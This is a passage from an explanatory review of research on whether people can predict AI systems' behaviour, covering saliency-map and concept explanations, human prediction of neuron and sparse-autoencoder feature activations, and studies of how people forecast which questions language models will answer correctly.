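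The Utility ratio understates how much explanations helped with the leaves. People without explanations averaged 75% on that task, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33, slightly below the 1.34 that Grad-CAM reached with the huskies. Averaged over the sessions, people made about 54% fewer errors on huskies and wolves with Grad-CAM, and about 40% fewer on leaves with SmoothGrad. By this measure, the results for those two tasks are closer, and the foxes are the exception.

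### One hidden cause or many

The husky network followed one rule that people would not expect, which was to look for snow. Someone who tries to predict its answers from ears and muzzles will do badly, but heatmaps that repeatedly highlight the snow make the rule easy to guess, and the rule then applies to almost every new image. This fits well with Popowski and colleagues' finding that people predict an algorithm best when it follows a single familiar concept.

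Suppose instead that a network is right on half of a test and that its errors are divided equally among ten unrelated causes. Each cause accounts for 5% of the test, so someone who works out one cause gains at most 5 points. Fifteen examples balanced between right and wrong answers contain only seven or eight errors, so most of the causes appear once or not at all. Even an explanation that accounts perfectly for each of these errors might help little in predicting the next one.

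The fox results look like this second case, although nobody counted the causes of the network's errors. People who saw no explanations scored 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% in the three sessions, so they were no better at predicting the network after ten more examples. The same group improved from 55.7% to 62.9% with huskies and wolves, and from 70.1% to 78.6% with leaves. In those two tasks, people learned some of the pattern from examples alone and more of it when they also saw heatmaps.

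Colin and colleagues explain the failure differently. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the network, but not what about those parts mattered. If the map highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know whether a pointed tip or a broad base counts toward "kit fox". For huskies and wolves, knowing the location was enough because the highlighted region was obviously snow. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The regions looked very similar for every method on the foxes, and methods generally helped people less when the regions looked more alike.

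The researchers suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but one of their own results doesn't fit. Integrated gradients highlighted regions that were more alike on the leaves (0.411 on the researchers' scale) than on the foxes (0.388), yet it still helped people with the leaves. Similarity probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. The account based on many causes also explains why examples without heatmaps didn't help.

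*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about "where" and "what". The researchers showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a bump, and the class depended on whether it pointed up or down. The curves had many other peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the one that determined the class. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area so that it only partly covered the bump.

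| Overlap between the map and the bump | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Even with perfect maps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and many of the others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. These people knew exactly where to look, had only one rule to find, and got 20 practice trials with feedback, but they didn't work out what to look for. A single hidden rule is therefore not enough if people can't recognize the feature it depends on, and a bump in an unlabeled curve is less familiar than snow. The experiment had no group without maps, so it measured how much accuracy people lose when the map is wrong but not how much a correct map helps.

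If people need to know what a network is responding to, explanations that name it should do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tests explanations based on visual concepts on the same three tasks and finds them useful in practice. The strongest evidence comes from self-driving cars. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) modified a car's planning network so that it rates each possible path by concepts such as "close to another vehicle" and chooses a path using only those ratings. A screen shows the concepts to the driver.

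On a private track, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the screen showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car braked in the same place. The label correctly described how the car was classifying the scene, which is what someone needs to know to predict its behavior.

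Kenny and colleagues then showed 100 people online replays of drives on public roads in Las Vegas. In surprising situations, people who saw the concepts better predicted what the car would do if something changed. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.61 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.20 to 1.01). In ordinary situations the concepts made no significant difference. The study can't be compared directly with the fox experiment, because the explanations were on the screen and the researchers picked the surprising moments to match concepts they could display. But as with the huskies, one unexpected cause accounted for what the network did in each surprising situation.

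Heatmaps may also help people predict ordinary image classifiers. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps predicted a network's outputs with 60.7% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The study had 64 participants, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

### Liking an explanation

Asking people whether an explanation is good would take much less work than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal's participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had given its output. If these ratings were a useful substitute for testing, people should have predicted better after explanations they rated highly. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income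 records was almost the same. These results leave room for a weak link between ratings and accuracy, but make a strong one unlikely.

The average rating for each method doesn't match how much it helped either. On income records, the composite display had the second-highest rating, 5.10, but improved accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. Prototypes had the lowest rating there, 4.20, although they produced one of the two gains in the experiment.

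Baer and colleagues found a closer connection between people's ratings and how well they predicted, but only among people whose heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. Most of this connection disappeared when the maps were even slightly wrong. In the group with the worst maps, average accuracy was barely above chance, yet 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. People have no way to notice that an explanation is misleading, so their ratings are least informative in the cases where a warning would be most useful.

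Whether people can state the rule doesn't reliably show whether they can predict the classifier. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect maps, only 12 could describe the rule correctly afterward. The other 11 named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, or no pattern at all. They may have recognized the right shape without being able to describe it. A prediction test is a safer way to find out what a person knows about a model than a questionnaire or an interview.

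### Did the repeated test distort the results?

Colin and colleagues criticize Hase and Bansal's design on two counts. People predicted the same items twice, always first without explanations and then with them, so any improvement could have come from practice instead of the explanations. People also saw the true labels while they studied, which might lead them to think about the right answer instead of the network.

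The first criticism is fair, but practice would make explanations look better than they are, so it can't explain why so few of them seemed to help. In the forward test, the changes for the five methods averaged 0.2 points, so a second attempt made little difference unless the explanations did harm that cancelled out the benefit of practice. Practice is a bigger concern in the counterfactual test, where scores rose with all five methods, by an average of 6 points. Only a group that repeated the test without explanations could have shown how much of that rise came from practice. The prototype method's gain comes from this test, which is one more reason to doubt it.

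Testing the same people twice also has an advantage, because comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability between people. Using separate groups requires many more participants, whom Colin and colleagues could recruit because they ran the study online and each session took only a few minutes.

Whether an experiment should show people the true labels depends on the situation it is meant to imitate. The choice hardly matters with film reviews or pictures of huskies, because people can see the right answer themselves. They can't with income records, but a lender using such a system would often find out later who had repaid a loan. Removing the labels would make the test cleaner but less like the lender's work.

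Colin and colleagues also found no benefit with the foxes after correcting both problems, which is the best reason to think that the design did not determine the result. Their positive results came from different models as well as a different procedure. Design does matter in general, though. Meta-analyses of a related question, whether explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI's advice, find only small gains over the advice alone, and larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias.

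Researchers still use both designs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the two-phase test to language models' explanations of their own behavior. *ConSim* (2025) uses the study-then-predict design, with a language model in place of the human participants.

### Reading an explanation and remembering it

Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, measured how much worse people predict when they can no longer see an explanation. They trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous and wines as high or low quality, then summarized each network as a decision tree and as a list of weights. Both summaries agreed with the network on 90% of the test items. The 340 participants saw one kind of summary, or a mixture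 of the two, on some trials and predicted without it on others. They got feedback after every prediction.

With the tree on the screen, people predicted the mushroom network correctly 78.7% of the time and the wine network 74.8%. Without it, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both. People who learned from weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them, and they reached 72.3% on wine without any summary. A tree gives exact thresholds, which are easy to look up but hard to memorize. With weights, people only need to remember, for example, that alcohol matters a lot and in which direction. LIME also gives weights, which might be part of why it seemed to help with income records, although its weights change from one input to the next.

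Neither summary was better overall. When people could see the summaries, they did better with the tree than with the weights on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), where the relationships were less linear. The experiment also lacked a group that got only feedback, so it's unclear whether, or how much, the tree contributed to the 63.9%. The researchers had turned away another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check, so the average person would probably benefit less from either summary.

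The participants also had to change one property of an item so that the network's label would change, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation. This was much harder. On wine, people who had learned from weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those who had learned from the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues noticed that the tree group made smaller changes, probably because they aimed for the tree's thresholds, which they remembered. The network's thresholds could lie some distance beyond those.

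In *Transferable XAI* (2026), a study with 400 participants, explanations for one task helped people with a second, related task. But the score measured how closely they could estimate the explainer's output, so someone could score well and still be wrong about the network wherever the explainer differs from it.

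## Predicting the activity of units inside a network

Heatmaps showed people which parts of a photograph influenced a network's output, but often not what it was about those parts that mattered. One way to investigate this is to study the network's units one at a time. A unit in the middle of an image network might be highly active for photographs with striped fur and almost inactive for photographs of the sky. Someone who works out the pattern should be able to predict the unit's activation for a new photograph.

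To test whether people can predict a unit's activity, researchers usually ask a two-choice question. A participant studies reference images that strongly activate the unit, often next to others that activate it very weakly. The participant then sees two new photographs and says which one will activate the unit more. Guessing is right half the time. In most of these studies a unit is a channel, which responds to the same small pattern at every position in the image, and its activation is its average response over all positions.

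### Two ways to show what activates a unit

The simplest reference images are natural examples. Researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. But things in photographs often occur together. If a unit responds to feathers, its top photographs will show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit is responding to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky.

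Feature visualization avoids photographs and builds an image from scratch. A program starts with random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and adjusts all the pixels to raise it. If x is the image and a(x) the activation, one step is

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

where ∇a(x) lists the effect of each pixel and η sets the size of the step. After thousands of steps, the image should contain only what drives the unit. In practice the plain method gives noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints. They shift and rotate the image slightly along the way, for example, or require a set of images to differ from one another. What people see therefore depends partly on these choices.

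### Photographs beat synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared natural images with feature visualizations as aids to prediction. They were the first to measure how well people predict activations in a network's intermediate layers. In their first experiment, ten people who knew about image networks answered questions on 45 units of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. For each unit, they saw the nine strongest and nine weakest reference images. The two test photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's activation, to make the task as easy as possible.

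People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without any reference images. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, although the researchers had included photographs only as a baseline for the synthetic images to beat.

Borowski and colleagues argue that photographs are the right test because people want to understand what a network does with natural images, though this may seem unfair when one of the two aids also consists of photographs. Synthetic images activate a unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs do, which may be part of the problem with them. But when the researchers stopped generating the images at the point where they activated the unit only as strongly as a photograph, the results hardly resembled anything meaningful.

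A second experiment tested 10 experts and 13 lay people on 80 units. With a single strongly activating image, people were right 73% of the time for photographs and about 64% for synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right 91% of the time for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. The photograph score is almost the same as in the first experiment, but the synthetic score is 10 points lower, so the benefit of synthetic images is harder to estimate.

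Experts did no better than lay people. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result is plausible. General knowledge of image networks doesn't include what a particular unit responds to, and both groups had to infer that from the same pictures.

Participants found out the right answer after every question, and lay people in particular said this helped them find new strategies. Because the next question was about a different unit, the feedback could teach people how to approach the task but not how any one unit behaves. The scores therefore measure how much people can learn about a unit from a set of examples in a few seconds. Someone who studied a single unit for an hour might do better.

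Some units were much easier to predict than others. All ten people in the first experiment were right about units whose images showed clear object parts or shapes. The hard units had very varied reference images or responded to something small, such as eyes. Six of the ten people were wrong about one unit when they saw synthetic images, but only one was wrong when they saw photographs. For another unit it was the other way around. The researchers say they were often surprised that people found the right answer.

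Studies of newer feature visualization methods do not always ask people to predict activations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares three of these methods by asking raters to describe what a set of images has in common and to score how clear it is. In the experiments with classifiers, however, people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they predicted.

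### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization argue that it isolates the cause of a unit's activation. If so, it should help people predict what happens when that cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with a form of counterfactual simulation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, covering part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more.

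Both copies show the same scene, so a person has to know whether the unit responds to a dog's eyes, fur or whole face, not just that it responds to pictures of dogs. Five groups of 50 online workers each saw a different kind of reference image and answered 18 questions without feedback.

| Reference images or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |
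| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: prefer the patch that covers the plainest area | 63% |

With reference images of any kind, people scored about 7 points higher than without them and about 4 points higher than a simple rule. The synthetic images helped no more than photographs did.

One of the other forms was a photograph blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the unit. It showed people exactly where to look in nine examples, but they scored no higher. People who know where the evidence is may still not recognize it in a new case, as with the unlabeled curves in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

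The study's two lead researchers answered all the questions themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Some questions were hard because the two patches had similar effects on activation, and people generally did better when the difference was larger.

### Are newer and larger networks easier to predict?

A larger network has more units, so it might be able to use a separate one for each thing it detects, which would make each unit easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), more than 1,900 people answered two-choice questions about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

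With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. The researchers found no difference between networks as large as the 10 points they had decided in advance would matter in practice. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), than on GoogLeNet. Networks that classified images more accurately were no easier to predict.

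Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) therefore replaces the people with a program whose scores correlate highly with theirs.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found a flaw in the two-choice question. They repeated the test for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range. These reveal little about the unit, so people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. They could still compare the two options with the weakly activating images and rule one out.

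This makes it hard to compare networks. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is about 26 points above its own. But dividing each gain by the distance between the baseline and 100% makes the two networks about equal, at 57% (23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for the transformer).

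Colin and colleagues then tried a different task with six vision transformers. They also stopped using single units, because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Instead they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of a whole layer as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b

Here x is the list of activations, each v is a feature's fixed pattern across the layer's units, each f is the strength of that feature for the current input, and b is a constant. There are many more features than units, but only a few features can be active at once. In this study the limit was 38 out of 7,680 for most of the networks. This design is meant to give each feature a single meaning.

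Participants saw a synthetic image, the nine photographs that activated a feature most, and heatmaps of where it was active in each. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to be active. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. For a click above the average, the formula is

score = 50 + 50 × (p − m) / (100 − m)

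where p is the percentage of the image that is less active than the chosen spot and m is the percentage that is less active than average. If m is 80 and someone clicks on a spot where p is 90, the score is 75.

| Network | Trained on | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Images with category labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Images with category labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
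| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 |

The four networks trained without category labels are foundation models, meant for many different uses. All four scored below ViT-B, the network of similar size trained with labels. Across the six networks, accuracy at classifying images didn't significantly predict the score, though with so few networks a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. Features were easier to locate in networks where they were active in compact regions, and this correlation (0.91) was significant.

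In a separate task, people described features in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, although its features were the hardest to locate and different people's descriptions of them agreed least. For the clicking task, the researchers chose photographs in which the feature was important to the network's classification, so people predicted where it would be active but never whether it would be active at all.

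### Written descriptions of a language model's features

For language models, the usual aid is a sentence in plain English. The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activation at each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short description of what activates it.
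2. A language model reads the description and a new passage, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a.

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

The score compares the simulator's predicted activations with the neuron's actual ones. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For example, if the description is "words about rain", the simulator will predict a high activation at "poured" in "it poured all night". But if the neuron actually responds to past-tense verbs, it will be just as active at "walked" in the next passage. The simulator will predict no activation there, so the score will fall.

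The OpenAI researchers applied the method to every neuron in GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the descriptions to which the method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates. Researchers still use the method, now often to describe the features of sparse autoencoders, as in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

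In all this work, a language model makes the predictions. Automatic scores also have weaknesses, such as the shortcuts that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines. A few recent studies have had people make the predictions instead.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, left out the description of the feature. They looked at five short passages, four that activated a feature and one that didn't, and tried to identify the one that didn't. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. Over 56 features, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

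A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly scored lower than the humans on the same task, but largely the same features were easy for both (a correlation of 0.84). The humans were the researchers, so the result is little evidence of what an untrained person could do. It does show that people can recognize many features without putting them into words, like the participants who predicted well from heatmaps but couldn't state the rule.

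When people rely on a description, its precision matters a lot. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2, a language model from Google. A standard description said that one feature was about coding syntax and web development, but a passage written to match that description did not activate the feature at all. The paper's method trains a language model to write descriptions and rewards those that lead to passages with high activations. It connected the feature to the programming language Dart, and a passage about Dart activated the feature more strongly than any example on record.

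In a test by He and colleagues, three people read descriptions of 50 features. For each feature, they had to choose between a passage that strongly activated it and a passage on a similar subject that didn't activate it at all, so a vague description would be of little use.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features from a medical search system. For each feature, they read one passage and rated from 1 to 4 how likely it was to activate the feature. Their average rating correctly classified 27 of the 30 passages. All three errors were among the 15 passages that did activate the feature.

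The score is high, but the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 that had scored best in automatic tests, so it describes the easiest part of the system. Averaging five opinions also removes individual mistakes, so one expert alone would probably have done worse. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

### From one unit to the whole network

Most of these tests use inputs that activate a unit either very strongly or hardly at all. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated their test for two networks with less extreme photographs. One photograph activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection did, and the other activated it more weakly than 99% did. People who had studied photographs did much worse than in the original test, and those who had studied synthetic images did little better than guessing.

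The 99th percentile is a small step away from the extreme, although in a collection of 1.28 million photographs, 12,800 still rank above it. The units that were easiest to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy away from them. A network uses moderate activations in its calculations too, so someone who can predict only the extremes knows little about what it does with an ordinary photograph.

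The features of sparse autoencoders may be easier to predict. Paulo and Belrose were right 78% of the time on the strongest activations and did worse on weak ones, but still much better than guessing. However, each feature is inactive for most inputs, and the tests don't reflect that. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of passages, and a person recognizes 90% of those but also wrongly accepts 10% of the rest. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, they score 90%. In 10,000 ordinary passages, they correctly accept 90 and wrongly accept 990, so only one in twelve of their "active" predictions is right. The medical experts didn't wrongly accept any inactive passages, but they were tested on only 15, so their true rate of wrong acceptances could still be well above 10%.

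Units that respond to several unrelated things are even harder to predict. If a unit responds to both dog faces and car wheels, the nine photographs that activate it most may all show dogs, and a person who studies them will fail to predict its response to car wheels. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to avoid this problem, but the method doesn't make every feature clear. For one in seven of Paulo and Belrose's features, people could barely tell which passage didn't belong.

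Information can also be spread over many units, so no single unit shows it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, are harder to understand than certain combinations of neurons and give a less complete account of the network.

Even someone who could predict every unit in a layer fairly well would still have to combine them. In a simple network, a unit in the next layer has the activation

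a = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

where the a's on the right are the activations in the layer below, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. As with the hotel reviews, knowing about the separate terms doesn't tell a person whether the sum is above zero. Small errors also add up. If a person is right about each unit 92% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they will be right about ten units at once only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

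Researchers can directly test whether predicted activations are good enough by putting them into the network in place of the real ones and letting it finish its calculation. If the predictions capture what matters, the output should hardly change. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

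## Guessing which questions a language model will get right

People who use a language model need to predict whether it will get their next question right, which is called failure prediction. They seldom need to know what its features are doing. The participants in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study could learn Vicki's habits because each saw only one question. A language model accepts any question, so the answers a person has already seen may have little to do with the next one.

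### A forecasting game about GPT-4

In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) put 28 tasks online and asked visitors to estimate the probability that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would solve each one. The tasks ranged from naming the capital of France to finding the best move in tic-tac-toe. The game scored these estimates by log loss, so answering 50% every time would give an average loss of 0.69.

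A stored results page from Carlini's game lists the other players' average loss on each task. The loss is above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 tasks. The exceptions are the capital of France (0.118) and a calculus exercise (0.558). The mean across all tasks is about 1.40, which is what someone would score by giving the actual outcome a 25% chance every time.

Players would therefore have done better, on average, by leaving every guess at 50%. Most of them may still have leaned the right way, because a few confident mistakes can raise the average loss a lot. The largest loss on the page is 6.908, or −ln(0.001), so the game seems to treat complete certainty as 99.9%. If four in five players are certain and right about a task and the fifth is certain and wrong, the average loss for that task is 1.38.

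The page records the results of one player of Carlini's game, who forecast on the correct side of 50% on 15 tasks and had an average loss of 1.23. Three forecasts with the maximum loss account for 60% of that player's total. If the player had answered 50% on those three tasks, the average would have been 0.57. A second player's loss never exceeded 2.32 on any task, but many smaller errors brought the average to 0.85.

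The scores are good evidence that the players were overconfident, but a poor estimate of how well people in general can predict a model. Visitors chose to play, and some may not have been serious. If everyone had given GPT-4 a 99% chance of knowing the capital of France, the average loss would have been 0.01. About 16 players in 1,000 entering zero would be enough to raise it to 0.118. Carlini also asked visitors to suggest questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, which make people look worse at predicting than ordinary questions would. The game covers only GPT-4 at launch, and Carlini warns players that newer models probably behave very differently.

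### How people generalize from one answer

In everyday use, people form expectations from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. Let b(x) be the chance that a person gives a model of answering question x correctly, and b(x | x′) the chance they give it after seeing its answer to another question, x′. The change in belief is

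Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x).

Online participants first forecast whether a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their forecast. The researchers didn't name any model. They collected 18,972 of these judgments about questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven of the tasks came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from law to chemistry, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that earlier language models found difficult.

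For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their forecast at all. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of a model's arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's forecasts, and showed more pairs of that kind in the next stage.

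The researchers tested BERT on 492 further pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning that when one pair changed people's beliefs and another didn't, BERT ranked the first higher 81% of the time. A program given only whether the model had answered x′ correctly scored 0.60, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People's generalizations therefore follow shared patterns that depend on what the questions are about. GPT-4 predicted them less well than BERT, scoring 0.64, though it had only ten examples to learn from.

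Errors change people's minds more often than successes do. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of a change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The effect also depends on how difficult the question seems. People are unlikely to expect more of a model in chemistry after it correctly answers an easy question about colors, but they may well expect less if it gets that question wrong. One participant explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

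These habits can mislead because a model's abilities are not as connected as a person's. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people treated AI agents as a single general intelligence, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Llama 2, a model from Meta, answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but then couldn't say which of two actions was clearly wrong. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

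### Why a better model can give worse results

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Model B correctly answers every question that model A does, and others as well.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After a few trials, the user correctly concludes that model A can only do arithmetic and gives it just those 100 questions. Model B solves a multivariable problem, so the user assumes it can also do the easier calculus and gives it all 300. Each right answer is worth one point.

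| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Total if an error costs half a point | 100 | 150 |
| Total if an error costs nine points | 100 | −700 |

Model B is the better choice as long as the penalty for an error is less than one point. With a larger penalty, the weaker model gives better results because the user knows its limits. If the user also knew about model B's gap, model B would earn 200 points whatever the penalty.

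The researchers prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models, even if one is right on every question that the other gets right. The better model must fail at least one question, and the weaker one must answer at least one correctly. If people give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker one only a question it can answer, the weaker one scores higher. The proof doesn't show how often people choose questions this badly.

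To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them against people's expectations. For each question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's forecast, and α is the weight on errors. Someone who loses α points from an error and gains one from a right answer should use the model only if b is above α/(1 + α). When α is 9, for instance, that threshold is 90%. The researchers divided the average score by the highest possible one, so perfect forecasts would earn 1.

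| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

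The support for this conclusion is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold, an error counts 99 times as much as a right answer, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong. By that measure, people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance on questions it failed, compared with 61% for Alpaca. That difference is tiny for a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and the forecasts came from BERT's imitation of people. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes GPT-4's main advantage, that it makes fewer errors. Even if people would trust GPT-4 slightly more on the questions it fails, as the ranking implies, it might still do less harm overall.

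### Judging difficulty by human standards

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues asked people to generalize from answers that came from either humans or language models, without telling them which. People's confidence matched the results better when the answers came from humans. They may have been applying rules that work for predicting other people.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested one such rule, that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. Computer scientists have long known that this can be wrong. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists it as a common fallacy about AI and quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that "easy things are hard".

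Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult. It missed about one question in five at every level of difficulty, a pattern no human test-taker showed.

The researchers then paid 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to forecast those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten of the questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its true success rate. But the forecasts fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed with difficulty, so people overestimated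 it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

People were also often far too certain, giving ChatGPT a 100% chance of success in 43% of their forecasts. If it missed these questions as often as the others, about 8% of all forecasts were completely certain and wrong. With the cap in Carlini's game, those forecasts alone would add more than 0.5 to the average log loss.

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the mistake with a formula:

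perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

λ measures how much a person treats the AI like a human, from 0 (judging it on its own terms) to 1 (treating it exactly like a human). As questions got harder, forecasts for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as forecasts for humans, which might suggest a λ between 0 and 1. But the forecasts from the most optimistic tenth of people predicting human answers had almost the same slope as the forecasts for ChatGPT, so people may instead have thought of ChatGPT as someone who is very good at math.

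This way of thinking also affects what people learn from a mistake. Suppose a strong student misses 2% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and a weak student misses 20% and 80%. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, an easy miss lowers the chance that they are strong to 9% (2/22), but a hard miss lowers it only to 38% (50/130). This reasoning is sound for students, but on this test an easy miss by ChatGPT was no more informative than a hard one.

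The participants updated as if they were judging a student. In the experiment's second part, they forecast whether ChatGPT would answer a hard question correctly, saw its result on another question, and forecast again. A success raised their forecasts more when the other question was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. Each extra 10 points of difficulty made the rise after a success about 1.6 points larger, but made the fall after a failure only about 0.8 points smaller. In another experiment with many trials, 15% of people over-relied on the AI when the researchers presented it as a "black box" without human traits, compared with 34% otherwise.

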